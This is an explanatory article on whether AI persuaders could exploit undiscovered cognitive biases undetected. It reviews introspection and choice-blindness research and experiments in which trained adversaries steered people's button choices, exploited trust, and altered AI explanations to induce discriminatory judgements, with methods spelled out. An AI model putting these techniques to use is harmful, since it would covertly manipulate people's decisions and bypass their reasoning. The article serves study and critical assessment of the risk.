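# Could persuasive AI exploit unknown psychological shortcuts, and would people notice?

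## The worry about hidden psychological shortcuts

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. The systems are mostly chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that converse in ordinary language, though product recommendations and altered photographs can also influence people. One worry is that an AI system told to bring about some outcome in other people, such as a purchase or a vote, might do so by exploiting a weakness in human thinking that no psychologist has yet described. The people affected would have no name for what was happening to them and might not notice it.

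No experiment has tested that whole claim. It does break into four links, which experimenters can test separately:

- Human thinking contains exploitable regularities that researchers have not yet described.
- An AI system can find them.
- The system can use them to bring about a commanded goal.
- People fail to detect this, or fail to resist it.

The claim needs all four, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others. A chatbot can win people over with well-chosen statistics, without using any hidden shortcut. A visual trick that nobody notices may be too weak to change a decision anyone cares about. Detecting an attempt at influence is also different from resisting it. Detecting it means noticing it and identifying what it pushes towards, while resisting it means being moved less by it. A shopper may know why the supermarket puts chocolate beside the till and still buy it.

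### Shortcuts, persuasion and manipulation

A shortcut, which psychologists call a heuristic, is a quick mental rule that saves effort and usually works. When the rule doesn't fit the situation, it often produces a systematic error in judgement, called a cognitive bias. In anchoring, for example, people estimating an uncertain number tend to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. Starting there is a sensible rule of thumb, since the asking price of a used car normally carries some information about what the car is worth. But the seller picks the asking price, and a seller who opens high can expect many buyers to haggle down from that figure, feel that they have done well, and still pay more than they would have offered unprompted. The seller can exploit this bias because it shifts buyers' estimates in a predictable direction, whereas random errors would give the seller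 no advantage.

Anchoring is well known, so a buyer can read about it beforehand and decide on a price at home. Nobody can prepare this way for an unknown shortcut or warn others about it by name.

An attempt to change someone's mind can succeed without exploiting a weakness. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as getting round that process by deceiving them. A slightly wider definition of manipulation suits this question: influence that bypasses or misleads a person's reasoning, usually by hiding its aim or its method. The car seller tells no lie by naming a high price, but the price influences the buyer whether or not the buyer thinks it a good reason for anything. Exploiting an unknown shortcut would nearly always count as manipulation in this sense,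 because people cannot inspect a reason that nobody gave them. Real cases can be harder to classify, since a chatbot can offer true and relevant reasons in an order that happens to exploit a bias. Researchers who want to measure manipulation need more formal criteria than a one-line definition.

### Why a machine might find what psychologists missed

The argument for the worry begins with the fact that a fairly small number of human experimenters compiled the catalogue of known biases. For nearly every entry, somebody had to suspect an effect, design a study to test it, and recruit dozens or hundreds of people, very often psychology students, so effects that nobody suspected went untested except by luck.

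One well-known effect was found partly by luck. In the 1970s the American psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked passers-by in shops to judge the quality of some clothing. They had meant to study the effect of smell, but their attempt to manipulate the smell of the garments failed. They found an effect of position instead. When four identical pairs of nylon stockings were laid out in a row, shoppers preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. Nisbett and Wilson also reported that, in the series of small studies to which this one belonged, most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many of the things they expected to have no effect did influence them. So two specialists in human judgement, working with situations they had chosen themselves, could not foresee what would sway people. This makes it plausible that there are other influences nobody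 has described. It does not show that any of them is strong, because a choice between identical pairs of stockings is about as easy to influence as a choice can be.

A program can find effective messages by trial and error. It can send out many versions of a message, record which ones get the desired response, send more of those, vary them, and repeat. No one has to explain why a version works, so the program can come to exploit a regularity in human behaviour that neither its owner nor any psychologist could describe.

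Scale matters here as much as patience, because small effects are hard to detect in small samples. Suppose 10% of readers respond to a message as intended, and an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from a new wording. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, with the conventional 5% threshold for significance, the experimenter needs about 200 people in each group if the new wording doubles the rate to 20%, but about 14,700 in each group if it raises the rate only to 11%. Few psychology laboratories recruit that many people, though a one-point gain across ten million readers would mean 100,000 extra responses. The large chatbot companies do have the audience to detect such small effects. In an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive put the share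 of the world's population using ChatGPT in a given week at 10%.

The loop only works with quick, reliable feedback, such as clicks or purchases, which a secret ballot doesn't provide. It also selects whatever works, which may be a clear explanation or a relevant fact. Unusual persuasiveness therefore doesn't show that a machine is exploiting a shortcut, known or unknown. Someone has to find out how its messages persuade people.

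Industry leaders have voiced versions of the worry. In October 2023, Altman wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. Lee (2023) reported the remark for Fox News in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Altman did not specify whether AI would persuade people by exploiting hidden weaknesses or by making better arguments.

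Altman came closer to describing a hidden shortcut in the 2025 interview. He recalled a warning that people shouldn't think they are immune to propaganda, because propagandists may just not have found what works on them yet. He then described a model that talks to the whole world, continually learns from it, and "subtly convinces you of something", though it doesn't intend to and nobody has told it to. Altman found this scarier than the usual stories of villains or rebellious machines. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less worried, saying that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade.

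Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, has a related concern. In the podcast interviews collected in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025), she says she expects AI systems to have a very good psychological model of people. Many of her worries stem from this, because such systems could seem to serve people well while sometimes deceiving them on purpose. In October 2026, Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive superintelligences would "one-shot" many people, possibly including himself. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes the posts by Altman and Musk, then argues that the strong effects found in studies have left little trace in elections or on social media. These remarks show that informed people, some of whom sell the systems in question, take the idea seriously, but they are not evidence for any of the four links.

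### The case that people are hard to fool

The main argument against this worry comes from evolution. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from other people. Listeners want information that is true and relevant, but speakers want to produce some effect in their listeners and do best to say whatever will produce it, true or false. If listeners lost out on average, they would do better to stop listening, and communication would die out. Since it has survived, they argue, people must be able to calibrate their trust well enough to benefit from what they hear, and this ability must have evolved together with the ability to communicate.

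Part of this vigilance is judging whether a speaker knows the subject and means well by this particular audience. Listeners also judge whether the content is plausible. They have to call up background beliefs to understand a sentence, and Sperber and colleagues suggest that the same beliefs let them check its plausibility with little extra effort. If a man believes that Gil is a doctor and then hears that Gil is 22, he notices the conflict at once and has to give up either the belief or his trust in the speaker. These checks start early in life. Infants of 16 months notice when someone misuses a familiar word, and by age four children can predict that a dishonest informant will tell them something false.

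People struggle to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with training and even when the liars are three years old, according to the research Sperber and colleagues review. To guard against deception, people must therefore rely on what a speaker stands to gain, how accurate she has been before, and whether her claims are consistent with one another.

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, a co-author of that paper, has drawn a stronger conclusion, most fully in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In his view, people are too hard to influence rather than too easy. In *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, published in Reason, he rejects the common picture of an arms race between deceivers and victims, in which a distraction is enough to make the victims' most advanced defences fail. He argues that our ancestors probably began like other apes, which ignore most signals (an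 adult chimpanzee does not even follow a pointing finger), and that humans could open up to more kinds of message only as they became better at checking them. On this account, disrupting or bypassing a person's higher faculties returns them to the older state and makes them stubborn.

Mercier's examples are techniques that were supposed to bypass reflection. After the Korean War, 23 of roughly 4,400 American prisoners chose to go to China, which fuelled fears of communist brainwashing. He thinks probably none of them sincerely converted, since they had collaborated with their captors and could expect a court martial at home. The cinema experiment in which subliminal messages supposedly made audiences want Coca-Cola never took place, and later experiments found no meaningful influence of such messages on behaviour.

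Laboratory evidence for automatic belief has also weakened. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about the meaning of words in Hopi, a Native American language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people believe a statement first and need effort to doubt it. But participants could infer nothing from learning that a statement about a Hopi word was false. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements that would matter if false, such as that a certain man is a good father, the automatic acceptance disappeared.

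The failed attempts at persuasion that Mercier describes used crude methods that ignored how their targets responded. A system that adjusts its next message to the last reply is a different sort of persuader, so the history of brainwashing is little evidence of how well it would work. Mercier's explanation of stubbornness also doesn't fully apply to chatbots. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that people discount much of what reaches them because the modern environment rarely lets them trace the source or argue back, but that they change their minds quite readily in conversation when given good arguments. A chatbot lets people argue back, so by this reasoning it should meet less resistance than a poster or an advertisement, which is good when its arguments are sound.

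In the same interview the host, Rob Wiblin, objected that evolved defences may not suit a new environment, and compared persuasion with snack foods that thousands of food scientists have engineered to taste better than anything in nature. Mercier answered that the mismatch is less dramatic than it looks, since even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. This is a fair point about scale, but it is also a concession, because a steady error of that size is enough to make people overweight.

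People use vigilance, as Sperber and colleagues describe it, to check communicated claims. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, likewise lists checks on the plausibility of a message, the competence and goodwill of its source, and the quality of its arguments. Shoppers who favoured the right-most pair of stockings had no speaker to distrust and no statement to compare with what they already believed. Any hidden shortcut that works through order, timing or layout would avoid these checks in the same way, but one that requires people to accept a false and consequential statement would have to get past them.

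The usual reply is that such influence rarely matters to the person influenced. Rival brands of toothpaste are nearly the same, so a shopper loses nothing by responding to shelf position, although the sellers may gain a great deal. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier accepts this but argues that the same responsiveness leaves people open to manipulation and deception. That seems right, because a habit that is harmless when choosing between identical products can do harm when choosing between loans, and people may not drop it when the stakes rise.

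### Why introspection is a weak alarm

People who miss an influence at the time can't rely on catching it later by asking themselves why they chose as they did. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know* collected the classic evidence for this. After the shoppers had chosen their stockings, the interviewers asked for their reasons, and no one mentioned position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as though they had misheard the question or were dealing with a madman.

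In another of the studies, 81 male students memorised word pairs and later named the first example of a category that came to mind. Some of the pairs were cues. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but almost none gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. About a third agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them, but only after the experimenters suggested it. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as the cues could have swayed.

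Overestimating an influence on one's judgment is as much of a problem as underestimating it, and an unpublished anchoring study that Nisbett and Wilson describe found both errors. Sixty students estimated how people at their university had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some first learned how one supposedly random participant had behaved, which gave them an anchor. The anchor's effect ranged from very strong to none. The students reported relying on it moderately every time, so nobody could have told from their answers when it had worked.

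An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier suggests where such answers come from. His subjects had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. Many got stuck until Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. Most then solved the problem within a minute, but fewer than a third credited the hint. Some subjects had earlier seen a weight twirling on a cord, a cue Maier had found to be useless. All of them said that this cue had helped and that the swinging cord had not. Apparently they were picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and had little access to the actual one.

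Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the supporting studies used inappropriate statistical tests. A reanalysis of one related study found clear evidence that people did have some access to the causes of their judgements. The critics wanted research on when people have such access, not whether they have it. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The stockings test is also somewhat unfair, because each shopper sees one row of stockings once, while the position effect appears only in the totals across all shoppers, which only the experimenter has. A shopper could not detect it by introspection. This is a good criticism of the claim that people lack insight into their own minds, but it gives no reason to expect that people will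 notice a hidden influence, since a person influenced by a machine is in the shopper's position and only the machine's operator has the totals.

Group averages also cannot show that any particular person gave a false reason. A Swedish team found a way round this by studying an effect they call choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents their method as a remedy for the lack of a research programme continuing the 1977 work. In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the chosen picture and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, he used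 a conjuror's double card to hand over the rejected face instead.

Participants spotted only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. The total was no more than 26% even after counting every later sign of suspicion, including remarks in an interview afterwards. Participants with unlimited time to decide noticed slightly more swaps than those given two or five seconds. It made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Raters who did not know which choices were real found the reasons people gave for choices they had not made as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real ones. Some of these reasons were plainly invented on the spot, as when a participant who had picked a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Others still fitted the original face, so the first preference had not always vanished.

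Some participants may have noticed the swap but been too polite to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the interviews afterwards ruled this out, but the same team conducted them, so politeness could still have affected the answers. Participants may also have cared little about the faces of strangers. The same laboratory later swapped samples of food and drink after people had tasted or smelled them, and participants caught no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even for pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. These are still small choices, such as which jam someone prefers, so the results don't show that people would lose track of a political conviction as easily.

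The timing of the trick matters more for the worry about AI, because the swap came after participants had decided and so had not steered their preferences. Johansson and colleagues say that their experiment warrants no conclusions about the mechanism. The result concerns what people can tell an investigator later. A person who gives a fluent, sincere account of why he bought a product or changed his mind may be describing what moved him or unknowingly making it up, and neither he nor a listener can reliably tell which from the account alone.

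## A learning program that biased simple choices

Nisbett and Wilson came across the stockings effect by accident. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a program that searched for such effects on purpose. They borrowed the idea from computer vision, where researchers had found that changes too small for a person to see can make an image-recognition program misclassify a picture. Dezfouli and colleagues wanted to know whether human choice has similar weak spots, and whether a machine could find them automatically.

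### Practising on a simulated person

A program that learns by trial and error needs a lot of practice. The programs in this study trained for up to a million steps, more than any volunteer would complete, so the researchers first built a simulated person for them to practise on.

The simulated person was a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that training tunes to fit data. This one was recurrent, meaning it kept a running memory of the game so far. After every turn, it took in what the player chose and whether the choice earned a reward, updated its memory, and gave a probability for each possible next choice. The researchers trained it on records of people playing with nobody trying to steer them, until it gave high probabilities to the choices those people had made. It was tiny by current standards, with ten memory units for the two-button game described below.

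They then froze this network and trained another program, the adversary, to control it. On each turn, the adversary receives the contents of the simulated player's memory and sets the next reward or picture. It scores whenever the simulated player does what the researchers specified. Reinforcement learning, the standard technique for learning by trial and error, gradually shifts the adversary towards the moves that earn the highest total score over the game. The adversary can therefore learn moves that help only much later, such as giving generous rewards at the start.

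Finally, the adversary plays against real people. The simulated player no longer makes choices, but it still tracks the real player's choices and updates its memory, which gives the adversary a current summary of that person. The researchers supply only the goal, such as getting people to press the left button, and the adversary has to find a way to achieve it.

### Steering people towards one of two buttons

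The two-button game comes from a competition to bias people's choices as strongly as possible, which Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). A player chooses between two buttons 100 times. After each press, a smiley face means a reward and a sad face means none. The aim is to make the player press one of the buttons, the target, as often as possible. Rewarding only the target would make this trivial, so each button must carry a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 turns. The player never sees whether the button they didn't press carried a reward.

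The adversary can exploit that last rule. Suppose the simulated player predicts a 90% chance that the person will press the target next. If the adversary puts a reward on the other button, it counts towards the required 25, but the person has only a one-in-ten chance of finding it. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" the other button's rewards. If all 25 of those rewards fell on turns like this, the person would find two or three of them on average. If the target's 25 rewards fell on similar turns, the person would find 22 or 23. The person would therefore find rewards far more often on the target, even though both buttons carried the same number.

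A textbook model of learning shows why burning works. In this model, the person keeps an estimate *V* of what each button is worth, and after each press corrects the estimate for the pressed button by a fraction α of the surprise:

*V*(new) = *V*(old) + α × (*r* − *V*(old))

Here *r* is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. If α is 0.5 and both estimates start at 0.5, one reward on the target raises its estimate to 0.75, and one unrewarded press of the other button lowers the other button's estimate to 0.25. The person then presses the target more often. A button's estimate changes only when the person presses it, so burned rewards don't raise it.

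Dezfouli and colleagues trained the simulated player on the choices of 484 people who had played the game for Dan and Loewenstein. They then recruited 157 other people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 40 cents plus one cent per reward. The recruits pressed the target on 70% of turns on average, compared with a baseline of 50%. The simulated player had pressed it on 76.4%, so the adversary was somewhat less effective against real people.

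Simulated games show some of the adversary's tactics. In one, it began by repeatedly rewarding the target button. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other button's rewards while the player wasn't choosing it. It also rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later and hardly changed the player's behaviour. When the player strayed, it briefly increased the target's rewards. In another game, the simulated player tended to try the other button, get nothing, and return to the target on the next turn. The adversary put the other button's rewards on those return turns, so the player missed them.

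### Causing slips and winning trust

The other two experiments gave the method different kinds of control. One tested response inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual action. Players saw 350 pictures in quick succession and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90%, but not for the rare kind. The adversary tried to cause as many mistakes as possible by changing only the order of the pictures, without knowing how a particular player was responding. The researchers trained the simulated player on the responses of 770 people who saw the pictures in random order. The 139 people who saw the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for random order.

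The adversary mostly moved the rare pictures towards the end, when people in the training data were already more likely to press by mistake. It could not group them too closely, because a cluster would have made players more alert. Dezfouli and colleagues concede that the excess may seem modest, but argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a bare task. The weakness was already familiar, since most people know that their attention slips late in a monotonous job.

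The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor receives 20 units and sends some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee decides how much of it to return. The adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The simulated investor learned from the choices of 232 people who had played against random repayments.

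Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It earned significantly more than the random trustee. It used an old confidence trick, beginning with high repayments, as much as 75% when the investment was small, then cutting them sharply once people were investing more, and returning nothing in the last round.

A separate version, which 155 people played against, aimed to equalise the two players' total earnings. An investor who sends *x* units and gets *y* back ends the round with 20 − *x* + *y*, while the trustee keeps 3*x* − *y*. These are equal when *y* = 2*x* − 10, so if the investor sends 10 and gets 10 back, both end up with 20. If the investment is below 5, the trustee ends up with less than the investor even after returning nothing, so the adversary had to get people to invest more. It made generous repayments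 early on to build trust, and later repaid in proportion to the investment. The final gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with the random trustee or the profit-seeking one, so the same search, with the same control over people's experience, can serve a benign goal as well as a selfish one.

### Did the program find anything new?

A familiar principle explains most of what the adversary did. People repeat what has earned them a reward, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described about a century ago as the law of effect. Dezfouli and colleagues describe the patterns their adversaries exploited as implicit generalisations of the traditional cognitive biases, but leave the exact relation to future research.

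The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula for reward learning much like the one above, and it got simulated Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time. When they swapped the opponents, the adversary trained on human data reached only 55.2% against a simulated Q-learner, and the one trained on Q-learners reached 58.1% against the simulated human. This suggests that the human-trained adversary also relied heavily on ways people depart from the textbook formula. The habit of returning to the target straight after one failed try may be an example, and it is the nearest thing in the study to an unknown shortcut. The swap took place entirely in simulation, though, and it compared people with only one textbook model.

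Other research also finds regularities that the textbook models leave out. In *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019), Dezfouli and other colleagues had already fitted a recurrent network to people's choices and found processes that were largely inconsistent with Q-learning, which people's overall performance had hidden. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (2025), LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues used software that proposes equations to fit data, a method more common in physics. They found that people update their expectations nonlinearly, whereas traditional models often assume a linear rule. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues question the usual assumption that a handful of gradually updated quantities sum up a person's past rewards. By contrast,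 *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) reports that a small set of established mechanisms, fitted jointly to many experiments, accounts for a surprisingly broad range of behaviour. Machines therefore seem able to find undescribed regularities in human learning, but these may mostly refine what psychologists already know.

The winners of Dan and Loewenstein's competition used no trained model, only a hunch that people like regularity for its own sake. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning program. At first it rewards every second press of the target button, then every third, then every fourth and so on, and the pattern stops if the player tries the other button. The other button's rewards mostly fall on turns when the target is also rewarded or on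 the last few turns. The 262 people who played against the program chose the target 69.8% of the time, practically the same as with Dezfouli's adversary. The two results come from separate experiments, so they don't show which program is better, but the learned adversary has no clear lead over the program based on a human hunch.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that models based only on reward may be incomplete, but say they can't tell whether players liked the predictability, the feeling of control, or something else about the pattern. If they are right about regularity, human designers used a few hand-written rules to exploit a poorly understood feature of human choice.

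With a good model of the people it will face, a computer can search for ways to bias their choices without relying on a human hunch. There are about 6 × 10^46 ways to place 25 rewards on each button over 100 turns, too many to try them all, but the model can guide the search. Dan and Loewenstein showed in simulation how much the results depend on the model. A common-sense schedule that put the target's rewards first and the other button's rewards last got a simulated Q-learner to choose the target 55% of the time. A fixed schedule optimised for Q-learning reached 64%, and one that adapted to the player's choices reached 70%. When they optimised for a different model of learning, the fixed and adaptive schedules reached only 53% and 52%, less than the common-sense schedule.

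### Could the players have noticed?

Dezfouli and colleagues describe burning rewards without the players noticing, but they don't report asking the players whether they noticed. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues did not ask their players either, so neither experiment measured detection.

The design of the game makes detection hard. Players never see what the other button would have given them, so they can't tell an unlucky button from one whose rewards always come when they press the other. They also make no obvious error of reasoning, because the target button really does give them more reward per press. Learning from one's own results is a good rule when those results don't depend on predictions of one's next move, but the adversary uses such predictions to assign rewards.

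In *Behind RaCaS*, an account of how the winning program came about, one of its designers recalls that colleagues who tried the team's earlier schedules kept saying things like "I think I've figured out the logic." These colleagues were informal testers, not competition participants, but their remarks suggest that a steered player may feel in control of the game.

In this task, resisting the program is easier than detecting it. A player who tossed a coin before every press would be unpredictable, press each button about half the time, and collect 25 rewards on average, without suspecting anything. Players facing the winning program also collected only about 25. Those who divided their presses fairly evenly collected 28, against 24.6 for the rest, so following the pattern cost players a few cents.

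### Changing the reasons an AI gives

Button games are far from persuasion because the players receive no arguments. Li and Yin applied a similar two-step search to AI explanations, which are closer to arguments, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a paper from the 2024 machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Their participants made yes-or-no judgements with the help of an AI recommendation and an explanation that scored how far each piece of information had pushed the AI towards its answer. For instance, a prediction that someone earns over $50,000 a year might come with a high score for education and a low one for working hours.

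Participants did one of four tasks: judging whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. Li and Yin first collected data from 42 to 80 people per task and trained a small neural network to predict their decisions, with accuracy ranging from 65% to 79%. A program then adjusted the scores in the explanation, step by step, to make the network as likely as possible to predict a chosen decision. The AI's recommendation stayed the same, and the altered scores still had to support it on balance.

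In the harmful version, the altered explanations were designed to make people discriminate. For example, they pushed people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners, and to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Li and Yin compared the results with those of people who saw explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in false positives (wrongly saying yes) and in false negatives (wrongly saying no). The altered explanations significantly widened the false-positive gap for income and reoffending and the false-negative gap for biased text, but each of these three tasks showed the effect on only one of the two measures. For toxic text, the effect was only marginal.

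They also made a helpful version, which steered people towards the answer that a combination of human and AI judgement suggested was right. It improved accuracy in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal in the altered explanations, but their evidence is indirect. At the end of the study, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as usefulness, transparency and trust, and the ratings for altered and ordinary explanations mostly did not differ significantly. The exception was again toxicity, where people trusted the AI significantly less with the harmful explanations than with LIME's. Nobody asked participants whether they thought the scores had been tampered with. Each participant also saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare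 it with, and LIME's own scores agreed with the AI's recommendations about as loosely as the altered ones did. The study therefore shows that altered explanations can look ordinary, but not that people would miss them if they had reason to check.

This study is closer to the worry about hidden shortcuts than the button game is, because participants received what looked like a reason, and a program had chosen it for its effect on them. Li and Yin do not identify the psychological pattern that the search exploited.

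### How good are models of people now?

Dezfouli's simulated player could play only one game, and each new game needed new data and a new network. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, an attempt to build a general simulated player. The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Peter Dayan, who worked on the button game, co-wrote the paper.

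Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data it had not been trained on. They measured the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people chose. Centaur scored 0.44, specialised psychological models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56% for the choice the person made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well in new versions of familiar tasks. For example, its training included a two-option game, and on a three-option version it scored 0.42, against 0.98 for the specialised model.

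The paper also reports a shortcut, previously undescribed in a modest sense, that Binz and colleagues found with the help of two AI systems. People had chosen between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generated the suggestion that people counted the positive ratings and, if there was a tie, followed the most reliable expert. Both rules were well known, but as far as Binz and colleagues know, nobody had combined them this way. They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the new rule did not, and found that people had gone against the majority to follow a more reliable expert. A weighted mixture of the two rules fitted the data as well as Centaur did. The researchers picked out the promising suggestion and worked out the final rule themselves, and nobody used it to steer anyone.

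Binz and colleagues suggest that scientists could use Centaur to find which experimental designs would produce the largest effects. This is the same kind of search the adversary does, but for a scientific purpose. The search depends on Centaur behaving like a person when it runs by itself, which is harder than predicting a real person's next choice.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that a model that predicts people's choices well often doesn't behave like them when it plays alone. Their example is a model that repeats the player's last choice. In a game where people mostly stick with one button, it predicts nearly every turn correctly, because it sees what the real player chose each time. When it plays alone, it has only its own last choice to repeat, so it presses the same button for ever.

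Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur in a game where one button gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds reversed halfway through. In some runs Centaur never switched. Llama without the extra training adapted more convincingly, although it was worse at predicting individual choices. In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur didn't. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same game, but they measured overall reward and an exploration score, while Namazova and colleagues measured the share of best choices on each turn. On a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

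An adversary that practised against a simulated player who never abandons a losing button would learn to exploit that habit, and would then fail with real people, who do switch. Dezfouli and colleagues recognised this danger in their own method, because a search tends to push the simulated person into situations that nobody in the training data was ever in, where the simulation predicts poorly. They kept their networks small partly for this reason.

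Another criticism, that Centaur doesn't explain how people think, matters less here because a manipulator only needs predictions that stay accurate when the resulting manipulation is tried on people. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise points out that Centaur reproduces the human mixture of strategies in a task that tests planning, but has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead. These are good reasons not to call Centaur a theory of the mind.

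Work in 2026 has made simulated people more useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from fifty experiments on Centaur's simulated participants, and the theories could generalise to ten human experiments the agents had not used. The run took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes simulating a particular kind of person, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits, but says researchers must continually check any simulator against new human data.

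The newest general model, Chiron, uses data closer to everyday life. Ye, Huo and colleagues trained it on questionnaires, personal writing, online posts and social science experiments (*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, 2026). Given part of a person's record, it predicted other answers and choices with an average accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose language models. When it simulated experiments it had not trained on, it predicted the direction of the effect correctly about 90% of the time. Its estimates of effect size were off by 0.22 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.25 to 3.9 for the general-purpose models.

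That is a large improvement, but an error of 0.22 is still big compared with the effects a persuader would look for. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis that put the average effect of nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for unpublished failures. A model with Chiron's average error could not reliably distinguish a nudge of that size from one with no effect. Searching through thousands of candidate messages would make the problem worse, because the message with the highest predicted effect would often be the one whose effect the model had overestimated most.

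Conversation also has far more possible moves to search than the button game, where the adversary had four options on each turn, a reward or no reward for each of two buttons. A chatbot can say almost anything, and so can the other person. Centaur's training data concentrate on learning and decision-making, and social psychology had yet to be added. Most of the participants also came from rich Western countries. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which trained smaller models on the same data, argues that such abstract laboratory tasks limit the risk of misuse. It also notes that nobody has tested whether the models remain reliable in conditions more extreme than those in the data. Chiron's data are closer to social life, but it too predicts answers, choices and group averages, not how someone's mind changes over a long exchange.

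On this evidence, simulated people alone are probably not yet accurate enough to reveal hidden weaknesses in conversation. They are accurate enough for narrow, repeated decisions, which don't require a model as large as Centaur. Ten memory units and the records of 484 people were enough for the button game. If a simulated person proves inaccurate, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest testing the result on real people, retraining the model on their responses, and repeating the process. A company with millions of users could do this continually, or skip the simulated person and train its chatbot directly on how users react.

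## Images altered too slightly to notice

Dezfouli and colleagues needed records of hundreds of earlier players to steer people in the button game. Researchers have used altered photographs to bias people's choices without any such records. They computed changes that would mislead a machine vision system, then showed the altered photographs to people. The changes biased people in the same direction as the machine, but much less strongly.

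### How to compute an adversarial image

The altered photographs were adversarial images, which had also inspired the search by Dezfouli and colleagues. In the best-known example, a faint pattern is laid over a photograph of a panda. The pattern looks like random static but is calculated, and it makes a neural network label the photo a gibbon, while a person still sees a panda.

A digital picture is a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a picture 256 pixels square has 196,608 values. The network turns them into a probability for each label it knows. Calculus shows, for every value, whether raising it slightly would make "gibbon" more or less probable. The attacker moves all the values a little in the helpful direction, recalculates, and repeats. In symbols, the attacker looks for the altered picture *X*′ that minimises

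−log *P*(target label | *X*′)

while keeping every value within ε of where it started. The limit ε is the size of the alteration, in levels out of 255.

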